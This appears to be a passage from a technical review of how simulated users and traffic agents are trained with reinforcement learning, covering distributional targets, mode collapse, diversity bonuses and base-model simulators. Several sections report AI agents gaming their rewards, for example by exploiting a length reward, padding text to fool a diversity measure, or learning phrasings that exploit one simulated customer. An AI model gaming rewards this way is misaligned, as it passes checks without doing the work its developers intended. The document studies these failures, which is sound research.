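Ahmadi and colleagues trained on groups of four and evaluated on groups of 32. They started from a small model that predicts each road user's next half-second of movement, and held it close to this starting point with KL regularisation. On the challenge's hidden test set, realism rose from 0.7824 to 0.7867. They also compared rewards on the validation set, where the standard errors are about 0.0003:

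| Reward | Realism |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.7804 |
| Realism of the group, leaving one out | 0.7830 |
| Realism of each rollout alone | 0.7821 |
| Closeness to the recorded path | 0.7801 |
| Avoiding collisions and leaving the road | 0.7786 |

The reward for avoiding accidents is monotone, since fewer collisions always count as better, and it made the simulation slightly less realistic. The comparison doesn't establish that the simulated drivers became safer than real ones. But most of the drop in realism was in the features that describe position on the road, plausibly because the simulated drivers kept an unnaturally wide margin from the edge.

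Scoring each rollout alone did nearly as well as scoring the group, even though the optimum for individual scoring has less variety. This is probably because training made only one pass through the data and the model stayed close to where it started. Longer training would better test whether the group reward prevents a loss of variety.

A reward for closeness to the recorded path compares each simulated drive with a single human one. In *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024) use a reward that subtracts the distance from the recorded position at each step and a penalty for collisions. If 60% of drivers go through an amber light and 40% stop, going through gives the smallest average distance from the recorded positions, so the best policy under the distance term alone never stops. They report that their reward improved overall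 performance on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, so it can help a simulator that makes large errors, even though its optimum isn't the human mix of going and stopping.

Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, also used the realism meta-metric as a reward. Their system, SMART-R1, subtracts a fixed threshold of 0.77 from this reward, so that outcomes scoring above the threshold become more likely and those below it less likely. The threshold is about the average score before reinforcement fine-tuning. SMART-R1 scored 0.7858 on the challenge. In smaller tests, the standard algorithms lowered realism from 0.7734, to 0.7611 with PPO and 0.7701 with GRPO, while the fixed threshold raised it to 0.7740. A second round of supervised fine-tuning raised it to 0.7746.

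That last step suggests that optimising the metric had cost the simulator some of what it learned from human data, as Pei and colleagues argue. The evidence for it is thin. These tests used 2% of the validation scenes, and if scores vary between scenes as much as they do for Ahmadi and colleagues, the standard error would be about 0.002, several times the final gain. (Using the same scenes for each version makes the comparison somewhat more reliable than this implies.)

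### Which frequencies have to match

A simulator can produce the right share of angry turns but spread them wrongly across users. If people are angry in 3% of turns, 1,000 users with ten turns each will have 300 angry turns. Those could come from 30 users who are angry in every turn or from 300 who are each angry once. A developer testing whether an assistant can calm people down needs to tell these cases apart, so the target has to include how the number of angry turns varies between conversations.

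The order of events matters too. In the earlier two-turn example, anger in the first turn made anger in the second much more likely, and users were angry in 12.5% of all turns. A simulator that became angry at random in 12.5% of turns would match that figure, but it would be angry in both turns in only 1.6% of conversations, compared with 6% for human users.

Matching the population as a whole can hide similar errors. A simulated city could have the right distribution of speeds while its cars stopped at green lights and drove through red ones. Simulated customers could lose their tempers as often as real ones do, but at moments unrelated to anything the assistant did. Montali and colleagues compare behaviour within each scene because comparisons over the whole dataset were insensitive in their experiments. Within a scene, however, they pool values from different times, so a simulated driver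 doesn't lose points for braking two seconds later than the real one.

Likelihood handles much of this automatically. The log-probability of a conversation's human messages is the sum of each message's log-probability given everything before it, so a model that predicts every message perfectly also gets the build-up of anger and the reactions to the assistant right. Likelihood can still miss patterns across conversations. If one person is always curt and another always chatty, a model that doesn't know who is writing might make each new conversation curt or chatty at random, so that the population looks right but no simulated user has a stable manner.

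For frequency constraints and group scores, the developer has to choose the unit of comparison, and a more specific unit leaves less human data to compare with. There may be thousands of examples for estimating how often customers are angry, but only a few dozen for estimating how often they are angry on the fourth turn after a wrong refund.

### How far chat simulators are from people

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) used the conversation as the unit of analysis. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations between real users and ChatGPT, extracted each user's goal, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals with another assistant. A language model then described the user's behaviour in each conversation, covering requests, responses to the assistant, background information, style,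 and the function of each message. For each simulator and task, a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions of real and simulated users into 500 groups.

The share of conversations in each group gives one distribution for people and another for the simulator. Mehri and colleagues compare them mainly with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To compute it, they average the two distributions, take the KL divergence from each one to that average, and then average the two divergences. The order of the distributions doesn't affect the result.

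The best simulator for coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a divergence of 0.246 from real users, compared with 0.028 between two groups of real users with similar goals. The best for writing was UserLM-8b, which Naous and colleagues trained. Its divergence was 0.411, compared with 0.020 between the groups of real users, and its training data overlapped with the test conversations. Larger models weren't reliably closer to real users. Llama's 8-billion-parameter model beat its 70-billion-parameter one on both tasks.

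Gemini's simulated coding users asked for alternatives and rejected proposed solutions about as often as real users. They were too rarely terse, businesslike or commanding, showed far more gratitude and enthusiasm, and used more greetings and farewells. This fits the excess politeness found in the τ-bench comparison.

Some of the measured gap may come from the assistants, since the real users talked to different models from the one the simulated users talked to. A user who gets a better answer has less to complain about. The comparison between real users doesn't include this difference in assistants, so the difference probably makes the simulators look somewhat worse than they are.

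The descriptions seem to capture behaviour. Fifteen people looked at sets of three, with two from one cluster and one from another, and tried to pick the odd one out. They were right 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Changing the number of clusters from 50 to 2,000 barely changed the ranking of simulators.

Combining simulators can reduce the gap without any training. Mehri and colleagues chose one of two simulators at random for each conversation. Combining Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 lowered the divergence for coding to 0.226, from 0.246 and 0.248 for the two models alone. The improvement for writing was smaller, to 0.459 from Gemini's 0.466. Across 11 pairs, the combination had a lower divergence than its better member in six cases for coding and seven for writing, but adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to Gemma's 31-billion-parameter model raised the coding divergence from 0.297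 to 0.346.

With a fixed set of clusters, an equal mixture of two simulators can't have a divergence above the average of the two. It has a lower divergence than the better simulator only if the two make sufficiently different mistakes. If one simulator is always terse and another always chatty, choosing between them in the right proportions reproduces a population that contains both kinds of people. An obvious next step is to solve for those proportions, as in the frustration example, instead of using half of each. Each simulated user's manner would stay stable within a conversation, but the mixture couldn't produce behaviour that none of the simulators shows.

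A divergence like this could in principle also serve as a group reward, and Ahmadi and colleagues suggest using their leave-one-out method for other measures of whole populations. But a group of 32 conversations can fall into at most 32 of the 500 clusters, so the score would depend mostly on chance. A trainable version would need much larger groups or far fewer categories, such as five levels of frustration.

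### Objections to distributional targets

The most practical objection is the cost of collecting human data. A monotone score needs none, and a new product may have no transcripts at all. But estimating a few frequencies is much cheaper than fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of conversations. If 3% of turns are angry, 1,000 independent turns give a standard error of about half a percentage point, though a real sample would have to be larger because turns from the same conversation resemble each other. A developer who can't afford even this can't tell when a rising frustration score means that simulated users have become more frustrated than real people.

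A second problem is that somebody has to choose the features and their weights. In the 2025 version of the Waymo metric, collisions and leaving the road make up half of the weight, and the other eight features share the rest. This weighting reflects a concern for safety more than a finding about what makes driving realistic. The features may also be hard to measure, and a judge that scores exclamation marks as anger would still distort training.

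A distributional target reduces the damage from a poor judge because the developer can set the target using the same judge's ratings of real transcripts. If the judge rates every message half a level too high, the human average becomes 1.38 instead of 0.88, and a simulator that the judge also rates at 1.38 has the correct level of frustration. This works only while the judge makes the same errors on people and on the simulator, and training can change that. Even so, the simulator only has to match the human average, so training puts less pressure on it to produce messages that the judge overrates than a reward that grows with every increase in the score would.

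Features that nobody measures can drift. Frequency constraints limit this by keeping the simulator as close as possible to the reference model. Messages with the same value of the chosen feature keep their relative proportions, but anything correlated with that feature still shifts. Suppose that swearing occurs only in messages at frustration levels 3 and 4, in 60% of such messages from the too-polite simulator and 20% of those from people. Before reweighting, 0.6% of the simulator's turns contain swearing, compared with 2% of human turns. Afterwards, the simulator's frustration levels match people's, but 6.5% of its turns contain swearing. The developer can add swearing as a second feature, but only after somebody notices the problem. It is therefore worth comparing the simulator with people on features that played no part in training, even when every target has been met.

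Human data can be a biased sample, and matching it reproduces the bias. The conversations that Mehri and colleagues used were all in English, and customers who get angry enough to abandon a chat and telephone instead will leave a transcript that is calmer than they were. A known error is easy to correct when the target is an explicit frequency, because the developer can change 3% to 5% and solve for λ again, whereas likelihood training would need different transcripts or new weights for the old ones. A target can also depart from the data deliberately, as it does for Khalifa and colleagues' biographies.

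Behaviour that is almost absent from the data is harder to correct. Montali and colleagues note that several entrants designed their simulators to minimise collisions, which suits the Waymo recordings because they contain few crashes or near misses. Real roads also have distracted drivers, and a test of a self-driving car ought to include them. The researchers propose collecting more close calls from real driving or constructing difficult starting situations, because reweighting the few recorded crashes would mostly repeat the same accidents.

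## What diversity constraints can and cannot do

A diversity constraint is a rule or bonus that keeps a model's outputs varied. It is meant to prevent mode collapse, the concentration of outputs on one or a few kinds, as happened to the simulated users who answered almost everything with "I'm fine". The idea appeals to developers of simulators because a diversity constraint needs no human data. But a varied simulator isn't necessarily a realistic one, as the frustration example shows:

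| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Mean level | Chance that two turns share a level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 25% | 15% | 7% | 3% | 0.88 | 34% |
| Always mildly irritated | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Every level equally often | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 2.00 | 20% |
| Human shares in reverse | 3% | 7% | 15% | 25% | 50% | 3.12 | 34% |

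A diversity constraint would correct the simulator that is always mildly irritated. The simulator that uses every level of frustration equally often is more varied than people, but also more than twice as frustrated. The reversed simulator is exactly as varied as people, yet half of its turns are furious. Both the chance of a match and entropy depend only on the sizes of the shares, not on which behaviour each share belongs to. Matching the variety in real transcripts would therefore not rule out the reversed simulator.

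### Why the optimum is concentrated

It is natural to think of collapse as a training accident that better exploration would prevent. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common objectives call for it. They start from the tilted distribution that is optimal under a KL penalty. For any two outputs $a$ and $b$, the normalising constant cancels and leaves

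$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose customers respond to a refund offer with "ok" 70% of the time and "great, thanks" 30% of the time, and the reference model has learned these proportions. A judge scores "ok" at 0.80 and "great, thanks" at 0.81. The optimal policy produces "great, thanks" 32% of the time with β = 0.1, 54% with β = 0.01, and 99.99% with β = 0.001, the value that Gul and colleagues used. A 0.01 difference between two judge scores is probably noise, but at β = 0.001 it almost eliminates the more common reply.

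If both replies score 0.80, the optimum stays at 70% and 30% for every β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues count this as a second cause of poor diversity, because a correct answer that was rare in the reference model stays rare relative to the common ones. But it is the right outcome for a simulator whose reference model already matches people.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that under a KL penalty every output the reference model can produce keeps some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. Both results are correct, but that probability can be very small. With β = 0.001, "ok" keeps about 0.01%, so about nine in ten samples of 1,000 replies would contain no "ok".

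Researchers also disagree about the cause. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence that training implicitly minimises, and they use an approximation to the reversed order for reasoning tasks. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues think the shape of the target matters more. This second view seems right in the refund example, since a policy that matched the target perfectly would say "great, thanks" 99.99% of the time whichever order training used. The order matters when the policy can't match its target or training stops early.

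Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the target by adjusting the rewards. From the formula above, two outputs are equally likely at the optimum when

$$r(b) - r(a) = \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

MARA picks an anchor, a good output that the reference model often produces, and raises the rewards of rarer good outputs until this condition holds. If both refund replies score 0.80 and β is 0.001, raising the score of "great, thanks" to 0.80085 makes the split even. According to GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, the resulting target is uniform over good outputs and stays close to the reference model where there are no good outputs. They report better diversity without loss of quality for language models and models that design molecules.

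MARA's even split is a sensible goal for molecules, but it would make this simulator worse, because people say "ok" more than twice as often as "great, thanks". A developer can use the same algebra to match human frequencies instead. If $P(x)$ is how often people produce output $x$, a reward of $\beta\log\big(P(x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$ makes the optimum equal to $P$. The developer has to know $P$ to use this distributional target.

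### Drift during training

Even when several outputs tie for the highest score, training without a KL penalty can favour one of them. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a policy that chooses directly among a few outcomes and improves by small, noiseless gradient steps. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its advantage over the current average, then

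$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Training multiplies each outcome's advantage by its probability, so a common outcome gains faster than an equally good rare one. Suppose replies A and B both score 1, reply C scores 0, and the policy starts by choosing them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. By the time C has fallen to 1%, A has risen to 78% and B has fallen to 21%. When C reaches 0.1%, A is at 90%.

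But the drift slows sharply. Reaching 0.1% takes about nine times as long as reaching 1%, because the advantages of A and B shrink as C disappears. If every reply scored the same from the start, all advantages would be zero and there would be no drift. Sinha and colleagues overstate the result when they describe collapse as inevitable even between equal rewards and regardless of KL or entropy terms. Their equation produces drift between equally rewarded replies only while a lower-scoring reply remains, and a KL penalty changes the objective so that its optimum keeps A and B in their original proportions.

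The effect can still be severe in practice. In one experiment, an agent moves through a grid to one of two end points with equal rewards. Thirty-five paths lead to the first and seven to the second. An agent trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus found both end points early, but ended up going to the first nearly every time.

Their correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the outcome's frequency in the sampled group, with a floor on the frequency so that rare outcomes don't receive enormous rewards. This cancels the multiplication by $p_i$, so training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. They tested it on puzzles with many valid answers, such as finding every causal graph that fits some experimental results. The share of valid answers that the trained models found rose from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional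 structures, and from 10% to 61% for logical rules. Group size mattered a lot, and the causal-graph figure was only 18% with groups of four, the size Liu and colleagues used in *MUSE*.

For a simulator, making probabilities proportional to reward is no better than making them uniform. With the frustration score, the five levels would get probabilities of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. This simulator hasn't collapsed, but its mean frustration level is 3 and it is never calm. It would match human frequencies only if each level's reward were proportional to that level's share among humans. The method also requires counting outcomes, which is easy for five frustration levels but hard for free text, where hardly any two conversations are identical.

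### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

The oldest tool is an entropy bonus, which adds the policy's entropy, multiplied by a weight α, to the expected reward. The optimal policy then gives each output a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)/\alpha}$. If the policy only chose among the five frustration levels, a weight of 0.25 would give a mean level of 3.45, and a weight of 1 would give 2.49. Larger weights bring the mean down towards 2, the mean when every level is equally likely, but never below it. No weight can produce the human mean of 0.88, because the score raises the mean and the bonus only moves it back towards the middle of the scale.

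Messages are a harder case than levels because most possible strings of words are nonsense. Suppose there are 1,000 possible replies, of which ten are plausible and score 1 while the other 990 are nonsense and score 0. With an entropy bonus of weight 0.25, 64% of the policy's replies would be nonsense. With a weight of 0.1, only 0.4% would be, but small differences in score between plausible replies would then change their probabilities much more. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off in a small experiment with several conflicting rewards. A weak entropy bonus left the policy concentrated on the reward with the greatest weight, and a strong one spread it over actions that were bad under every reward.

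A KL penalty handles nonsense better, for a reason that an identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* makes clear:

$$-D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_x \pi(x)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

The KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a reward for outputs that are likely under the reference model. Nonsense is unlikely under that model, so a simulator that spreads into it loses more of this reward than it gains from the entropy bonus. This makes the KL penalty better for simulators than an entropy bonus alone. If the reference model was trained on human data, the penalty also carries information about where the centre of the simulator's distribution should lie, which an entropy bonus lacks. The penalty's coefficient still doesn't indicate where the drift should stop.

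### Bonuses for being different

Another approach rewards an output for differing from the others in its group. One version multiplies each output's reward by that output's average distance from the others, so the reward depends on the group, as the leave-one-out reward does.

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues show that multiplying reward by diversity can rank a worse policy above a nearly optimal one. In their example, answers A and B are correct and answer C is wrong, and the distance between two answers is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A policy that gives A 95% of the time and B 5% of the time is always correct but scores only 0.095. One that splits its answers evenly between A and C is wrong half the time but scores 0.25, because the C answers earn no reward themselves but raise the diversity score of each A.

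In this version the optimal policy is still an even split between A and B, but the bonus distorts the ranking of the policies that training passes through on the way there. When the bonus multiplies the average reward of the whole group, the optimal policy can change too. With large groups and diversity measured by average distance, the optimal policy gives the wrong answer 11% of the time.

A more basic problem for simulators is that a diversity bonus is itself a monotone score, so more variety always raises it. People are often repetitive, and most customers who get a refund say some form of "thank you". The bonus therefore encourages a simulator to be more varied than the people it simulates.

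A diversity bonus can also be exploited. If it measures the distance between conversations by comparing their words, a simulated customer can increase that distance by mentioning his parrot in one conversation and a leaking tap in the next, while complaining in the same way in both. The papers on diversity bonuses don't test this on simulators. But the models that Gandhi and colleagues trained found new exploits after a length reward was added, so a distance measure would probably be exploited too.

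### Treating the reward as uncertain

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues argue that a policy should be varied because nobody knows exactly which reward is right. Different users want different things, and judges make mistakes. Their method, called ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions), replaces the single reward with a distribution over reward functions. It samples a group of $n$ outputs $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ and, for each reward function $R$, counts only the best output in the group:

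$$J(\pi) = E_{R}\,E_{Y_1,\dots,Y_n}\Big[\max_i R(Y_i)\Big]$$

Suppose one reward function gives 1 point for A, another gives 1 point for B, and both are equally likely. A group containing two As scores 0.5 on average, while a group containing an A and a B scores 1. A second A adds nothing, so the best policy produces A and B equally often. An output that is bad under every reward function also adds nothing, so this scoring avoids the main fault of entropy bonuses.

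The method seems well suited to simulators, because the reward functions could represent the different things a person might do. In the frustration example, there would be five functions, each giving 1 point for a single level, with weights equal to the human shares. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues derive the optimum for this kind of problem, and it depends on the group size:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Mean level |
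|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (and the weights) | 50% | 25% | 15% | 7% | 3% | 0.88 |
| Groups of 2 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.33 |
| Groups of 4 | 47% | 33% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0.74 |
| Groups of 8 | 35% | 28% | 22% | 13% | 2% | 1.21 |

Small groups leave out the rarer behaviours, and large groups push the policy towards using every level equally often. None of these group sizes reproduces the human shares, even though those shares are used as the weights. A developer could choose different weights to compensate, but would need to know the human shares and work backwards from them.

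A model trained with ROSA on mathematics, using four rewards for different answer lengths, produced answers of all four lengths and was as accurate as a model trained in the ordinary way. ROSA also worked better than ordinary training when some judges on a panel of eight were wrong. This could be useful for simulators whose judges disagree about what sounds human.

None of this evidence comes from simulated users. MARA was tested on language and molecular models, and inverse probability scaling on grids, puzzles and molecules. Liu, Huang and colleagues found in *DiverseGRPO* that image generators trained with GRPO produce increasingly similar pictures late in training, which they attribute partly to rewards that score one image at a time. That cause applies equally to conversations. It is less clear that the remedies would carry over, because in these fields an extra distinct solution or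 picture is nearly always welcome, whereas an extra behaviour improves a simulated user only if real people behave that way, and about as often.

### Starting from a model that is still diverse

A different strategy is to avoid losing the variety in the first place. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, recommend using base models, which have had no assistant training. They call them persona mixture models because the text came from many different people. In a conversation $c$, the probability of a human message $u$ is an average over the kinds of person $z$ who might be writing:

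$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\,p(z \mid c)\,dz$$

A base model that has learned this mixture can in effect pick a speaker who fits the conversation and write as that speaker. Assistant training replaces the mixture with a single consistent voice.

Kang and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models (trained to act as assistants) on five collections of conversations. Two were logs of people using chatbots, one came from Reddit, and two were of people planning trips or making bookings. Each model wrote eight versions of a real person's next message.

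Their main measure of realism is MAUVE, which ranges from 0 to 1. A text encoder turns each human and simulated message into a list of numbers, and clustering these lists gives one distribution for people and another for the model, much as in Mehri and colleagues' comparison. MAUVE uses KL divergence to compare each distribution with mixtures of the two in different proportions. One divergence grows when the model leaves out things people write, and the other grows when it writes things people rarely write. The score is the area under the curve traced by the two divergences, and a score of 1 means the two sets of messages are indistinguishable by this test.

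They measured diversity among the eight versions separately. The Vendi score estimates how many of them differ in meaning, from 1 to 8. Self-BLEU measures how much wording they share, so lower means more varied. The results for Reddit were as follows:

| | MAUVE | Vendi score | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B, base | 0.966 | 6.2 | 0.015 |
| Mistral 24B, tuned | 0.900 | 5.1 | 0.079 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 0.967 | 6.4 | 0.011 |
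| Qwen2.5 14B, tuned | 0.773 | 4.1 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.955 | 6.3 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 14B, tuned | 0.777 | 3.3 | 0.314 |
| Mistral base proposes, tuned Qwen3 selects | 0.934 | 5.4 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3 base proposes, tuned Qwen3 selects | 0.924 | 5.6 | 0.034 |
| Tuned Qwen3 proposes and selects | 0.727 | 3.1 | 0.279 |

Every base model beat its tuned version on all three measures. Base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on MAUVE for both collections of chatbot logs. In the trip-planning conversations, where each simulated traveller has a list of preferences, tuned models expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 preferences per message, while people averaged 0.9 and base models 0.9 to 1.2. When the other speaker opened by asking how the traveller was, the person and the base model both replied that they were fine, while the tuned model replied with a request for outdoor seating.

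There is no human diversity score for comparison because each conversation contains only one real reply, so it is unclear whether a Vendi score of 6.4 is about right or too high. The perplexities suggest that base models may be slightly too varied. A model that matched people perfectly would have about the same perplexity on human messages as on its own. The Qwen3 base model had a perplexity of 13 on human messages and 21 on its own, so its messages were less predictable to it than human ones. The tuned version erred much further in the other direction, with a perplexity of 86 on human messages and 3 on its own.

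MAUVE compares a simulator's messages with people's messages but ignores the conversations they belong to. Shuffling the simulator's replies between conversations would leave its score unchanged, so MAUVE can't detect anger that comes at the wrong moments.

Kang and colleagues note that base models sometimes wander off the subject and can lose track of what the person wants in a long conversation. The experiments don't measure how much this matters over a complete rollout, because the models always continued a real conversation. Starting from a base model gives no protection if later reinforcement learning uses a monotone score.

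### Letting a tuned model choose

Kang and colleagues propose tandem models to correct the wandering. A base model writes several candidate messages, and an instruction-tuned model selects one unchanged. Like combining two simulators, this needs no further training.

The Reddit results don't support the paper's description of tandem models as the best overall. Selection lowered Mistral's MAUVE from 0.966 to 0.934 and its Vendi score from 6.2 to 5.4. It did help with the order of events in the booking conversations. Kang and colleagues labelled what each message did, such as asking for something or thanking the other speaker, and compared sequences of three labels with human ones. The tandem model's distance from the human sequences was 0.280, where 0 is a perfect match, and no base or tuned model of 14 billion parameters or more did better than 0.321. The selector probably discards messages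 that make no sense at that point in a booking.

Selection is a form of optimisation, since it favours whatever the tuned model prefers, but the number of candidates limits how strong that optimisation can be. With eight candidates, the KL divergence from the base model is at most 1.2 by the best-of-n formula, and no message can become more than eight times as likely as before. If a selector always took the angriest of eight human-like messages, 22% of turns would be furious, compared with 100% after unlimited training on the same preference. The mean anger level would still be 2.68, so the bound is not very reassuring.

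The bound also limits only increases. Selection can't make a behaviour more than eight times as common, but it can remove one almost completely. A selector that always took the calmest of the eight messages would choose a calm one 99.6% of the time and a furious one almost never. Losing the angry messages is the more likely error, because tuned models are too polite when they play users themselves.

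How the selector chooses matters as much as how many candidates it chooses from. One version of the tandem model scores the candidates and takes the best. Another goes through them in order and takes the first that meets every criterion in a rubric. If the rubric rejects only messages that are off-topic or contradict the user's goal, the second version keeps the acceptable messages in the same proportions as the base model, so an angry message that makes sense is as likely relative to a calm one as it was before selection. Taking the best-scoring message does not guarantee this, even if the selector judges each message very well.

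Kang and colleagues expect that closing the remaining gap will require a classifier that compares real and simulated messages and is retrained each time the simulator changes. Such a classifier could learn to recognise a simulator that always gives its most human-sounding reply. Unlike a diversity bonus, it would penalise too much variety as well as too little. It would not guarantee realistic variety, however. The method comes from generative adversarial networks, an earlier family of image generators in which, as Sinha and colleagues point out, researchers first observed mode collapse.

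## What an unrealistic simulator does to the systems trained or tested on it

Optimising a simulated user may make it behave less like a real person, and an assistant then trained against it adapts to whatever the simulator does. A simulated customer who never gets angry gives the assistant no practice in calming anyone down. The assistant may also learn habits that work only on this simulator, such as a phrasing that always gets the simulated customer to reveal its order number.

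### A correct reward with the wrong user

This can happen even when the assistant's own reward has no flaws. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks in which a customer-service agent has to change a database from a starting state to a target state while talking to a simulated customer. As in τ-bench, a program checks the final database, so an agent can't earn the reward by sounding convincing.

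They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, changing only the customer's temperature, which controls how random its output is. At temperature $T$, the model raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while 0.1 makes the most likely token dominate. If a single token decided the customer's mood in the frustration example, a temperature of 0.1 would make customers calm in 99.9% of turns, instead of 50%. A low temperature therefore removes variety without any training of the customer model.

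The agent trained with the low-temperature customer earned more reward, and sooner. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the customer. In the retail tasks, that agent's score peaked around step 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, its score didn't fall. The agent trained with a customer at a temperature of 1 earned less reward in training, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or rose, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

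The rise and fall resemble the curves Gao and colleagues measured, with the training customer as the proxy. But the proxy reward model in those experiments gave bad answers high scores, whereas the database check correctly recorded the agent's successes with this customer. A more accurate reward would not have prevented the decline, which happened because success with one predictable customer stopped carrying over to another.

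Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking and suggest that the agent learned phrasings that drew favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. They don't show examples, so the agent may instead have become used to a narrow range of conversations. GPT-4.1 is also a language model, so the experiment measures transfer between two simulators, not transfer to people. Their main result, a 79.5% success rate on τ²-bench, comes from tests with the same model that played the customer in training, although training used a temperature of 1.

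The agent's reward can also have a per-turn part. Zeng and colleagues measure how far each action moves the database towards or away from the target. They reduce the credit for an action that moves it away or breaks a rule, but add nothing for progress. Without this penalty, GRPO would reinforce the mistakes in a conversation that eventually succeeded. The penalty improved results for both sizes of model, and its benefit during training was clearer for the smaller one. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a framework for training agents on simulated users, compared ways of crediting turns and of scoring whole trajectories, and found that the trajectory score mattered more than finer distinctions between turns. Both kinds of reward still depend on how the simulated user behaves.

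### What people thought of the trained assistants

The most direct way to measure the damage is to train assistants on different simulators and let people use them. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* does this with assistants that start from the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and differ only in the simulator used to train them. All the simulators use the same 14-billion-parameter model. In the simplest version, the model is prompted to role-play a user with a given aim. The second version opens with a real user's first message, and the third adds personas, such as an impatient user. For the fourth, the researchers fine-tuned the model on human messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

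Two language models judged each complete conversation, and the assistants learned through GRPO to raise their average score. For the human test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with help from two unnamed assistants. On each of at least five turns, they saw both replies side by side, chose one and continued from it. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

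| Simulator in training | Judges' score with the plain role-player | Judges' score with the fine-tuned user | Checklist items met on WildBench | Win rate against the untrained assistant, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | 68.5 | 60.9 | 51.1% | – |
| Plain role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 | 53.6% | 50.6% |
| Role-player, real first message | 87.6 | 78.2 | 56.6% | not tested |
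| Role-player with personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | 57.7% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on WildChat | 88.7 | 82.5 | 61.5% | 58.1% |

WildBench is a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real conversations, each with a checklist for a good answer. The judges' scores are out of 100.

The four trained assistants look about equally good when the plain role-player acts as the user, but differences appear with the fine-tuned user and in people's judgments. People had no clear preference between the untrained assistant and the one trained on the plain role-player (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%). They preferred the assistant trained on the fine-tuned user to both, with a win rate of 57.3% against the one trained on the plain role-player.

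The judges may have contributed to the problem. Training on the plain role-player raised the assistant's score with the fine-tuned user by 12 points, yet people saw no improvement. Some of that increase probably reflects the judges' scoring preferences. But all the assistants trained against the same judges, so the judges alone can't explain why one assistant did better with people than another.

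Using a larger model as the simulator helped only when the simulator had learned from human data. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the checklist items. Moving the role-playing simulator with personas to a newer 32-billion-parameter model raised its assistant's score from 57.7% to 59.2%, which could be due to chance.

The result from tests with people is fairly solid for these assistants, but each simulator was used in only one training run, and the intervals don't cover differences between runs. Larger assistants might respond differently, and people tested these ones only on writing. More importantly, none of the simulators had been trained with reinforcement learning on per-turn scores. The study measures the harm from using a prompted simulator instead of one trained to imitate users, so the harm from an over-optimised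 simulator is still unknown.

### How errors build up over a conversation

As conversations got longer, the assistant trained on the fine-tuned user increased its lead over the one trained on the role-player with real first messages when the fine-tuned user was also the test user. The gap stayed about the same when that role-player was the test user.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, give a mathematical reason to expect growing errors. Suppose a conversation has $H$ turns and the assistant's reward in each turn lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. For turn $i$, add up the absolute differences between the probabilities that the real user and the simulator give to each possible reply. The average of this sum over the conversations that the assistant would have with real users is $\delta_i$, which can range from 0 to 2. If $J$ is the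 assistant's expected total reward, then

$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}| \le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

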